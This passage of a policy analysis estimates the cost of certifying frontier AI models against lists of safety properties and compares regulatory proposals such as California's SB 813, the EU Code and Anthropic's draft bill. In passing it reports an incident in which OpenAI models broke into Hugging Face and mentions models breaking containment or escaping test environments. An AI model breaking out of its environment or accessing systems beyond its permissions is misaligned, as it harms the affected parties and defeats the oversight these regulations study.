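Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, repeat a much higher estimate, that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system. They credit it to 2021 work by Laurer and colleagues. The 2021 draft of the Act placed its main duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring software, and legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later, so the estimate cannot include the cost of those rules. The 17% is also a maximum rather than a typical value.

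Applying the 17% figure to a frontier model gives an implausible result. Seventeen percent of The Future Society's €1.99 billion is €339 million, enough to employ about 800 people for a year at the highest salary in its estimate. Marino and Lane also cite a figure of up to €400,000 for some types of system. That is 17% of €2.4 million, so both figures could be reasonable for a modest product, where fixed paperwork makes up much of the budget.

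Official forecasts also deserve some suspicion. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed regular reports from developers of advanced models and estimated that these would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. Trade groups, which had a reason to guess high, objected that this was far too low, and the department did have a reason to guess low. Neither figure covered the cost of proving that a model is safe.

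### A budget for 4 and for 20 properties

A rough budget can include the number of properties. The short list might contain the four areas in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory testing in June 2026. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a Californian bill, lists them as cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The long list could split these further and add properties such as privacy and manipulation.

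The budget makes these assumptions:

- Four people spend four months designing, running and writing up the tests for each property, at $450,000 a year each. That is $600,000 per property.
- Each property gets 3,000 trials at Irregular's higher price of $40.18.
- Outside experts spend 30 days on each property at $3,000 a day.
- A laboratory or field trial with people costs $2 million. In a trial as large as Hong and colleagues', paying 153 people $30 an hour for 20 hours a week would take $730,000 of that. The short list needs one trial and the long list three.
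- Secure access for outsiders costs $1 million, and documentation and quality management cost $400,000, close to The Future Society's figure.

| Cost | 4 properties | 20 properties | Grows with the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $2.4 million | $12.0 million | Yes |
| Computing | $0.5 million | $2.4 million | Yes, less if tests share sessions |
| Trials with people | $2.0 million | $6.0 million | Only for some properties |
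| Outside experts | $0.4 million | $1.8 million | Yes |
| Secure access | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | Hardly |
| Documentation | $0.4 million | $0.4 million | Hardly |
| Total | $6.6 million | $23.6 million | |

Certifying five times as many properties costs about 3.6 times as much, and each extra property adds roughly $1.1 million. Staff costs make up half of the larger total, so sharing sessions between tests saves less than one might expect. If the 20 properties fell into five groups that each shared 3,000 sessions, the developer would save $1.8 million.

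The strictness of each requirement can matter as much as the number of requirements. If the permitted failure rate were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the computing for 20 properties would cost $24 million, and the total would almost double to $45 million. These figures are based on the prices customers pay, and a developer that runs its own model would pay less.

For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for California's main duties, certifying one model would cost 1.3% of revenue with the short list and 4.7% with the long one. A developer with $5 billion would pay 0.13% or 0.47%. If the larger developer released five models a year and could reuse three-quarters of the staff work after the first, it would spend about $82 million a year on the long list, or 1.6% of revenue.

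Based on The Future Society's investment figures, the long list would cost about 1.1% of the investment in a 10^26 model, and the short list about 0.3%. The Future Society's total therefore looks several times too low for thorough testing, but the largest developers could still afford it, as The Future Society concludes. For a 10^24 model, the long list would cost 36% of the investment, but neither the EU's strictest duties nor the American state laws apply to models that small.

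### The cost of delay

A delay costs a developer the revenue the new model would have brought in. Suppose a new model raises a company's revenue by 10%. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue would lose $9.6 million for each week of delay, or $38 million over four weeks, which is more than the whole budget for testing 20 properties. A company with $500 million would lose only $3.8 million in four weeks, less than it would spend on testing even four properties. A large developer therefore has more reason to complain about the timetable than about the cost of the tests, and the reverse is true for a small developer.

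These figures are for sales, not profit, and some customers will buy later. If the same rule delays every rival, the company loses fewer customers to them. But if approval takes four weeks, a model that is replaced after ten weeks, as Mythos 5.1 was by Mythos 5.2, spends 40% of its time as the newest model waiting for approval.

A longer list of required properties doesn't delay certification if different teams can run all the tests at once. An eight-week laboratory trial takes eight weeks whether the regulator requires tests for three other properties or 19. Certification takes longer when the same experts have to run the tests in turn, or when a safe model fails a test by chance and has to start again.

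Repeated rounds can be very expensive. At the 5% false failure rate used earlier, a safe model that must repeat every test after a failure needs an average of 1.2 rounds to pass on four properties and 2.8 to pass on 20. At four weeks per round, the average waits are 4.9 and 11.2 weeks. The larger company would lose $47 million during the shorter wait and $107 million during the longer one. The $60 million difference is about three and a half times the extra cost of testing the 16 additional properties once.

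Developers should therefore usually pay for more trials if these prevent false failures. In the earlier example of a model 20 times better than its limit, 174,000 extra trials raised its chance of passing all 20 tests from 5% to 61%. At $40.18 each, these trials would cost $7 million, which is less than a week of delay would cost the larger company.

The Future Society's budget includes the fee for a second evaluation but not the cost of the delay. It assumes that a 10^26 model spends three months in outside evaluation and has a 90% chance of needing three more. Unless the evaluations could be done during training, the delay would cost far more than the €410,000 budgeted.

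Delay also hurts people outside the company, such as hospitals, researchers and cyber defenders, who go without a better model for a few weeks. But if the model is dangerous, everyone else benefits from those weeks, so a regulator can't simply add the developer's lost sales to the social cost of testing.

### Who pays the evaluators?

Developers already supply much of what outside evaluators use, often as credits instead of cash. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. METR did the work with a model from the same family as those involved in the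 attack.

METR refuses cash from developers, so it doesn't need their money to pay its staff, but it still needs their credits. Kapoor and colleagues, whose project also received credits from OpenAI, gave up on one evaluation because it would have cost $20,000, and METR's investigation used 20 times that amount. A developer could weaken an inquiry into its own conduct just by giving fewer credits.

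Anthropic has proposed that governments fund evaluators or arrange a pooled fund, so that no evaluator depends on any one developer. The proposal, quoted in the Assembly Committee's analysis, would also bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the company they assess. If someone other than the developer allocates the pooled money, the developer can't reward a lenient evaluator with more work. The developer would still control access to the model unless a law required it to cooperate.

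California chose a different arrangement in SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, along with a companion law, AB 1405, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 creates a state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), like those in the federal FRONTIER bill. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates" but forbids any payment that depends on the result.

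That rule prevents the crudest form of bias, in which an assessor earns more for a pass, but a company can still hire someone else next year. An IVO that fails a model will receive its fee for that job but may reasonably worry about losing the next one. The state can suspend an IVO over a conflict of interest, though it would first have to notice that the IVO had been lenient. Having the state assign assessors, or requiring multi-year contracts, would address the problem more directly.

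SB 813 doesn't require audits. A developer that pays for one gets some benefit if it is sued over harm from its AI system, because the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

### Are there enough assessors?

In a letter opposing AB 1405, California's Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent", with too few standards and too few resources for complex audits. The Assembly Committee quotes the letter as a possible explanation for the failure of earlier bills that required audits. These groups represent companies that would have to pay for audits, so they have a reason to emphasise the shortage. But outside testers described much the same shortage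 when they told Axios that they couldn't keep up.

The number of assessors the industry needs depends heavily on the length of the list. Suppose five developers each release five models a year, and outside experts spend 30 expert-days on each property of each model. Four properties would take 3,000 expert-days a year, or about 14 full-time people, while twenty would take 15,000, or about 68 people. For comparison, Stan reports that the EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. A sudden demand for 68 specialists would push their fees above $3,000 a day, since AI companies compete to hire the same people.

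SB 813 may help by making the profession easier to enter. The law requires the Government Operations Agency to set criteria for IVOs by January 1, 2028, and Mondaq reports that an executive order from Newsom moved the deadline up to May 1, 2027. Applicants must explain their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. An earlier version of the bill assigned the writing of standards to a seven-member commission, and the Chamber of Commerce said seven people could not possibly have enough expertise. The final law gives the agency working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

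AB 1405 adds rules that protect independence and make assessors scarcer. From 2029, anyone selling an audit the law covers must register with the state. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, and they may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the previous 12 months. Many of the people best qualified to test a frontier model have recently worked for a frontier developer, though they could still assess a different developer.

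Demand for auditors is likely to grow before the supply does. Illinois now requires annual audits of large developers, and the companies that signed the White House Accord promised to hire an auditor by the end of 2026, months before California's criteria for IVOs are due. SB 813 directs the agency to accept reports prepared for similar requirements where practicable, which would save some duplicate work. Mondaq notes that a company would still have to check for gaps between the two sets.

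### The burden on smaller developers

Certification costs depend mainly on the model and the list of properties to be certified, and hardly at all on the size of the company. In the illustrative budget, a developer with $500 million in revenue and one with $5 billion both pay $23.6 million to certify 20 properties, which is 4.7% of revenue for the smaller company and 0.47% for the larger. Similarly, The Future Society estimates that compliance costs only 70% more for the largest model than for the smallest, although the investment is 33 times as large.

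Large developers can also spread the cost of designing a test over more releases. They may already have the researchers and secure facilities needed for testing, which a smaller company would have to find for its first model. A long list of required tests could therefore protect leading companies from competition, even if nobody intended it to.

Legislators can avoid much of this by tying duties to revenue. Illinois's audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the FRONTIER bill divides developers into tiers. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, according to the Assembly Committee. Both could presumably afford the audits, so their support is weak evidence of how heavy the burden would be for a company just over the threshold. That company would go from paying nothing for audits to paying the full cost, which gives it a reason to stay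 small or put off a sale until the next financial year.

A developer's revenue is also a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. A company that earns very little can release a model that helps with biological weapons, and giving a model away doesn't make it safer. A regulator that exempts small companies because of the cost has to accept that risk or find someone else to pay for the tests.

A levy on revenue would make the same tests affordable for large and small developers. Suppose one developer earns $20 billion a year, another earns $500 million, and each certifies one model against 20 properties. The two certifications would cost $47.2 million in total, which a levy of about 0.23% would cover. The smaller company would pay about $1.2 million instead of $23.6 million, and the larger one about $46 million. The larger company would no doubt object to paying for a rival's tests, and the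 smaller one would have less reason to keep its own tests cheap. But the regulator could base its requirements on what each model can do, without first checking whether the developer can afford them.

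## How can testing be reduced without dropping requirements?

A regulator can keep 20 requirements and still ask for much less testing than 20 full sets of tests. The safest ways to reduce testing are to test mild risks less thoroughly than severe ones and to reuse evidence that still applies. Methods that make benchmarks cheaper to run are riskier, because they tend to skip the tests that would reveal a rare failure.

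### More rigour where failure is worse

Aviation regulators grade software by the worst thing that could happen if it went wrong. DO-178C, the main standard for software on commercial aircraft, has five levels, each with its own number of objectives. Some objectives require someone other than the author to check the work.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need a separate checker |
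|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much lower safety margin or heavier crew workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The FAA's *AC 20-115D* tells applicants to satisfy all the objectives for their software's level, so a lower level has fewer objectives, but none of them are optional. Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but six times as many that need a separate checker.

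An AI regulator could grade safety properties in the same way. Suppose four of the 20 properties concern catastrophic harm and have a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 trials, eight concern serious harm and have a limit of 1 in 1,000, and eight concern minor harm and have a limit of 1 in 100. By the 3/n rule, the developer would need 146,400 clean trials, compared with 600,000 if the strictest limit applied to all 20 properties. At Irregular's price of $40.18 per trial, grading would save about $18 million. The regulator could also reserve outside experts for the four catastrophic properties, which in the earlier staffing example would cut the number of experts the industry needs from about 68 to 14.

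Grading fails when someone puts a property in the wrong class. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructs the argument that DO-178C leaves unstated and observes that this argument relies fundamentally on a separate safety process, in which engineers decide how bad each failure would be. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's new MCAS flight-control software in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly correct the problem. Two crashes involving MCAS killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

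Classifying an AI failure is harder because its severity depends on what the model is connected to. A tendency to ignore instructions is a nuisance in a chatbot but could be catastrophic in an agent that runs a power station. The regulator would have to grade each property for a stated setting, and again when the setting changes. It would also have to write its own objectives, because DO-178C expects developers to trace each line of code to a requirement, and a language model's weights aren't lines of code.

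### Lists written for one kind of product

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, originally relied on seven general assurance levels. A higher level meant an evaluator had examined the product more thoroughly, but the vendor largely chose which security claims to submit. Two firewalls with the same level could therefore have met quite different requirements.

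From about 2009, the American scheme moved to protection profiles. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA oversees, approves a profile for each type of product, such as firewalls or mobile phones. Each profile lists the security requirements and the tests for each requirement. NIAP wanted evaluations to be achievable, repeatable and testable, so that different laboratories would reach the same result. It expects evaluations to finish within about six months. Evaluations at the higher levels of the old system could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

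A profile for AI coding agents might focus on sabotage and unauthorised access, while one for customer-service models might focus on privacy. Developers would probably save the most by sharing tests. In the earlier budget, staff work costs $600,000 per property. If three-quarters of that pays for designing the test and five developers split the design cost equally, each saves $360,000 per property, or $7.2 million across 20 properties. Signatories of the EU Code already recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods.

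A problem that a shared test misses can go undetected in every model that takes it, and developers have more reason to train on a test that everyone uses. If nobody has yet written a profile for a new kind of product, the regulator must either keep the product off the market or assess it against a list meant for something else.

Profiles suit products built on a frontier model better than the model itself. A customer-service company may have no use for the model's biology capabilities, but a thief who copied the weights could use them. The regulator would still have to test the underlying model against the full list of requirements, but it could do so once for all the products built on it.

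### Evidence from a similar model

The EU Code lets a developer do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets three conditions, which the developer applies to each risk separately:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on suitable lightweight benchmarks, ignoring negligible errors and small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
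- No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards would materially raise the risk.

The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have passed a full risk assessment. The developer must also know the model well and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

A model that qualifies is exempt from outside evaluation before release. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, sets out two more exemptions. The developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, and if the model qualifies on every identified risk, the developer can skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office.

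*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that simultaneously trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, which are Anthropic Claude models of different sizes. If the company can demonstrate that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it can rely on much of the same evidence for Sonnet. If three of the five models each developer releases in a year were smaller versions like these, the industry in the staffing example would need about 27 outside experts instead of 68. Flagship models would need as much testing as before, since a new flagship normally scores higher than the last one.

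The benchmark comparison can mislead if the benchmark has too few questions. On a 200-question test, the scores of two models that each get about half the questions right typically differ by several points by chance. If the new model is really five points better, it still has about a 16% chance of scoring no higher than the reference model. With 2,000 questions, that chance falls below 0.1%. The Code calls for a safety margin wide enough to cover such errors but doesn't specify its size.

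Small increases can also add up over several generations, a concern thezvi raised about Anthropic's argument for Mythos 5.2. The Code offers some protection, because a reference model released since July 2025 must have undergone the full assessment. On a strict reading, a model that underwent only part of the assessment cannot serve as the reference for the next one. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped parts of the assessment. Anthropic could release two more models in that time at its recent pace.

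Aviation regulators reuse evidence when a manufacturer modifies an approved design. The manufacturer generally has to show that the change and the areas it affects meet current requirements, while earlier findings still cover the rest. Boeing obtained approval for the 737 MAX this way, as a modification of a 1960s design. An international review later criticised the process for focusing on individual changes and giving too little attention to how they interacted across the whole aircraft.

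Changes inside a language model are even harder to isolate, given the side effects that Meng and colleagues found, but changes outside the weights are easier to contain. If a developer replaces a classifier, the developer's earlier tests of what the model can do without safeguards are still valid. Similarly, the same evidence about capability, though not about safeguards, can be used for both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

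### Cheap tests first

A developer can also run a cheap test for each property and save the expensive one for models that might be near the threshold. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for companies whose models trail the leading ones, exempts a model from full evaluation as long as it scores below set limits on benchmarks of general ability, scores below separate limits on benchmarks related to weapons, hacking and AI research, and has had no special training on chemical or biological data.

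The template leaves the limits for dangerous skills blank but says to set them well below the scores of human experts and existing frontier models. On one multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, for example, human experts score 79% and GPT-4o scored 57%, so a cautious company might set the limit at 45%. Once a model exceeds any limit, testers try to bring out its full ability, including by fine-tuning it for harmful tasks. They repeat this full evaluation for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one they evaluated, and at least every six months.

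The EU Code has a similar arrangement during development. Developers run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as an increase in computing power or access to new tools. The results help determine whether they broaden the assessment, deepen it or start a full one.

Suppose a cheap test costs $20,000 per property and a full one costs $1.1 million. If the cheap tests clear a model on 15 of 20 properties, testing costs $5.9 million instead of $22 million. But the cheap tests also weaken the limit on false certification. If a cheap test wrongly clears 10% of violating models, and the full test wrongly passes 5% of those it receives, a violating model's chance of certification is

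0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%

To bring this back to 5%, the regulator could require a full test that wrongly passes only 2.5% of violating models and a cheap test that wrongly clears no more than about 2.6%. By the 3/n rule, showing that the cheap test is that reliable would require it to catch all of about 115 models known to violate the requirement. Nobody has that many such models for biological weapons. It is more practical to set the cut-off so low that the cheap test clears only models far from the threshold, since a false alarm only leads to a full test.

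Staged testing reduces testing most for weaker models. A leading developer's new model will exceed any limit on general ability, though it might be far below the threshold for a particular skill. METR warns that the template's measures for frontier models may not be adequate for companies developing the most advanced ones.

### Fewer tasks and shorter runs

When a full test is necessary, the developer may be able to run only part of it. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) looked for smaller sets of tasks that would still rank AI agents in the right order. It used past results from eight benchmarks, covering more than 70 model configurations and 33 scaffolds (the software that manages a model's tools, memory and retries). Its method keeps only the tasks that agents solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts.

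The reason is that a task tells testers little about which agent is better if nearly all of them solve it or nearly all fail. In a standard model of test questions, the information from a task with success rate p is proportional to

p × (1 − p)

which is 0.25 when half the attempts succeed and about 0.01 when 99% do. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks, and the average correlation with the full ranking was 0.94. The eighth benchmark had only four tasks in the middle range, too few for the method to work.

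Smaller test sets predicted absolute scores less well than rankings. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, the share of variation in full scores that a smaller set could predict fell from 90% to 65% when the agents used an unfamiliar scaffold, while the rank correlation was still 0.92. Ndzomga advises against using the method to support claims about absolute capability, and a safety certificate is such a claim.

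The filter would be harmful when testing for rare failures. Suppose a safety test has 1,000 scenarios, and a new model fails ten that earlier models almost always passed. The filter drops all ten, so the test shows no failures. A random half of the scenarios would include at least one of the ten more than 99.9% of the time. Random selection gave less reliable rankings in Ndzomga's comparison, but the 3/n rule still works with a random sample. The filter also drops tasks that every earlier model failed, where a new dangerous ability might first appear.

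*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shortens each run instead of cutting the number of tasks. In one example, an agent fixed a software bug at step 23 and then spent 22 more steps checking its work. The system monitors an agent's actions with two small prediction programs, one predicting success and the other failure, and stops the run when either is confident enough. The researchers trained and tested these programs on more than 21,000 past runs, always testing on an agent whose runs they had left out of training.

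On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the system stopped about 35% of runs early and correctly predicted the outcome of 95% of those. It cut 26% of the steps and changed agents' scores by an average of 1.1 percentage points. Thirteen of the 16 agents kept the same rank. Shi and colleagues recommend using the method to compare versions during development and using full runs for final scores.

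An error of one percentage point is small for a coding score but very large for a safety limit. If 35% of runs stop early and 5% of those predictions are wrong, about 1.7% of all runs get the wrong result. In 3,000 runs that makes about 52 errors, while a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 allows an average of three failures. The predictions are also about whether the agent completes its task, not whether it acts safely. If a tester stops a run when the agent fixes the bug at step 23, the test will miss any harm the agent could have done later, such as deleting someone's files at step 40.

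Testers can sometimes stop early without changing the verdict. Once a model has done what a requirement forbids, the rest of that run can't change the result. A whole series of trials can also end early. In the design with 4,700 trials and at most one permitted failure, the tester can stop at the second failure. A model that fails 1 time in 100 would reach its second failure after about 200 trials on average, which eliminates 96% of the planned trials.

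### Waiting until AI can do the work

Staff account for half of the earlier budget for 20 properties, so automating their work could save more than shortening the tests. If AI did 80% of that work, the total would fall from $23.6 million to $14 million.

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes adding "automatability triggers" to laws, so that a duty would take effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work cheaply. The paper argues that this would cap costs for every company, whereas computing thresholds only limit the duty to companies that can probably afford it. The triggers would also give AI developers reason to expect a market for compliance tools.

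The paper's example is a law against exporting certain model weights without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million to train and that make a novice 50% more likely to succeed at engineering a pathogen, or halve the cost of doing so. The law would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could identify such models. That system would have to:

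- wrongly include no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones
- be available to every company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per evaluation
- produce a summary that a person can easily check

At $10,000 per property, testing 20 properties would cost $200,000. But showing that the tests meet the 1% limit on missed models would require them to catch every one of about 300 models known to be dangerous. The draft leaves the finding to the Secretary's "reasonable discretion", so the Secretary could accept looser evidence, but companies and safety groups could then argue for years about whether the trigger had been met.

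The paper acknowledges that models may become dangerous before the automation is available. This seems likely in biology, because an AI system that can judge whether a model would help someone engineer a pathogen probably knows enough to help with the engineering. A legislature could reduce the risk by setting a date after which the duty applies even if the automation isn't available. It could also limit the trigger to duties that are mainly paperwork, such as transparency reports, and require the most important tests immediately.

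Some work will remain expensive however capable AI becomes. The paper's examples are guarding a data centre, testing that needs human participants, and any rule with a fixed waiting period. An eight-week laboratory trial is one of the tests that need human participants.

The paper also suggests that a company that properly uses an approved compliance system could face fewer inspections or be presumed to have complied. That would reward automation, but a company might feed the system misleading information to get a favourable result. A developer that tested with its own model would also lose the separate checker that DO-178C requires for its most important objectives. A regulator could require a different company's model for those tests and have people grade a random sample of the results.

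### Inspectors who stay

Outside evaluators lose time whenever they have to negotiate access and learn how a company works. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, point out that some of the resources a review needs, such as management's time, don't vary with its scope. Their more thorough options call for a review every 12 months, and a company like Anthropic might release several models in that time. Assessors who stay inside the company can examine each model while it is being developed and check the company's own tests instead of repeating all of them.

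Two leading developers adopted this approach in late 2026. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports, whereas it could have vetoed METR's review of its misalignment case. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

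OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Six people don't have time to run a full set of tests themselves, so they would do better to repeat a random sample of Anthropic's tests and read the records of the rest. They have about 1,320 working days a year between them. If Anthropic releases five models a year and each has 20 required properties, that leaves 13 days per property, less than half the 30 days of outside expert time in the earlier budget. Anthropic wouldn't know which tests they were going to repeat, so it would have a reason to do all of them properly.

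Assessors with deep access can also leak what they see. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, someone who had found a weakness during a security review later used it to access Capital One's banking data. Recording which files each assessor opens and limiting access by role would reduce the risk but slow the work somewhat.

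Embedded assessors may also grow too sympathetic to the developer over time, a familiar worry about bank examiners. Both arrangements are still voluntary. A regulator that wants to accept the assessors' work in place of some tests could require the developer to keep giving them access after a bad report, and could rotate the assessors every few years.

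## Should the list of required properties be short or long?

Cheaper testing makes a long list easier to afford, but it doesn't determine what belongs on the list. Two very different proposals became public within ten days of each other in October 2026. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework whose scope ranges from cyberattacks to credit decisions. Politico then obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. It would let the government stop a model over only three dangers. Some would drop the fixed list and judge a model's total risk, and others oppose mandatory certification altogether.

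### A short list of catastrophic risks

Anthropic (2026) made the case for a short list in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June. Together with later remarks by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, the argument is roughly this:

1. A few dangers from frontier models are severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term.
2. The power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so the law should reserve it for those dangers.
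3. Liability and other laws still apply to everything else.

Developers should have to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, which the government may need to adjust as models change. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* names biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. It includes automated research because that could amplify the other three.

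The October draft is narrower. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it was likely to soon cause a disaster that killed or badly hurt more than 50 people, or caused losses above $1 billion. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An outside evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

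Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could do nothing about a model that might kill only a few people, or about AI-powered fraud. Cimino answers that the threshold doesn't remove a company's liability or the government's other powers. That is reasonable for fraud, because a court can order a company to repay stolen money, but much less satisfying for deaths. A model certain to kill 40 people would stay under the threshold, while one with a 5% chance of killing 2,000, or 100 deaths on average, might exceed it, depending on what a judge considers imminent.

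As reported, the draft also names biological weapons but omits chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, which the FRONTIER Act includes. The draft's own premises don't justify this omission. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, so the draft's list would leave out the one danger their experiment established.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, published by the newsletter Transformer, calls the draft much weaker than FRONTIER. The casualty and damage thresholds can't be the reason, since the FRONTIER text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) uses the same figures. Hashim's complaints are about enforcement:

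- Evaluators could certify themselves, whereas FRONTIER would license them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- The judge would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.
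- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and the draft would override state laws on frontier AI.

Bullock is less critical of the draft than Hashim is, calling it "pretty reasonable" in comments collected by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bullock suggests that the weaker parts stem from a fear that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse strong rulemaking and shutdown powers. Anthropic has reason to fear this, since the US government forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But that fear justifies only court review. It doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves, and Anthropic's own June framework suggested exploring licences for them.

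thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, adds that the July break-in at Hugging Face would have triggered nothing, because it didn't cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This seems too strong. Cimino says the draft requires developers to report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. The blocking power also concerns what a model might do next, so a cheap incident can be evidence of an expensive risk. A judge would have to accept that inference without a precedent, though, since Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident has yet caused damage on that scale.

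A law can also use a longer list for reporting incidents than for blocking models. FRONTIER has four triggers for a reportable incident, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of them require no harm. Reports of small incidents would give the government evidence about large risks without also giving it a reason to block every model that misbehaves.

Short lists have had a political advantage too. CSIS found that modest state laws that mirrored industry practice passed, while the most demanding proposals failed. That analysis ended in June 2026, before the summer's incidents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers of Congress. A longer list has better prospects now, although President Trump can still veto it.

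### Cantwell's longer list

The argument for a long list combines Cantwell's concerns with a more general worry about gaps:

1. AI already affects children, workers, patients and borrowers, and it can harm them seriously without causing a catastrophe.
2. Companies won't reliably prevent those harms unless the law holds them accountable.
3. A list of a few catastrophes will miss other dangers, including some that nobody has named.

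Federal rules should therefore cover everyday harms as well as catastrophic ones. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes six parts of the framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm through cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control, or agents escaping from secure test environments. Other parts would protect children and workers, require human oversight of AI in employment, health care, and credit, and let people challenge decisions that AI influenced.

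Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026) adds that models should not be released until an independent audit confirms that they meet the safeguards and standards. It is unclear whether that audit would cover the protections for children and workers, or whether those would be separate legal duties enforced after release. If they were separate, the list of conditions for release would be quite short and similar to Anthropic's in June.

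Several of the added protections could not sensibly be conditions for releasing a model, because they aren't properties of the model. Cantwell's framework singles out WISeR, a pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether Medicare will approve certain treatments. Whether it wrongly delays an operation depends on the approval rules and on the person who reviews the AI's recommendation. A frontier developer can't demonstrate in advance that every reviewer will be careful, so the organisation that runs the system should have to show that it works. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which favours certification, similarly says that current tests evaluate models when they should evaluate whole systems.

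Effects on the labour market are even harder to certify. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have required developers to submit models for federal testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the sponsors wanted evaluators to look for threats to labour markets and civil liberties as well as infrastructure. But a model may threaten jobs because it works well, and the developer can't fix that by improving the model. Cantwell asks companies to help fund apprenticeships and training, which they can at least do.

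Child safety is different because testers can pose as 13-year-olds in long conversations with a model and count how often it behaves badly. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than Social Media* describes a hearing where Cantwell drew out testimony that AI companions are a greater danger to children than social media. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, Miles Brundage favors covering such risks in one federal system of transparency and audits, because separate laws for each risk could leave gaps.

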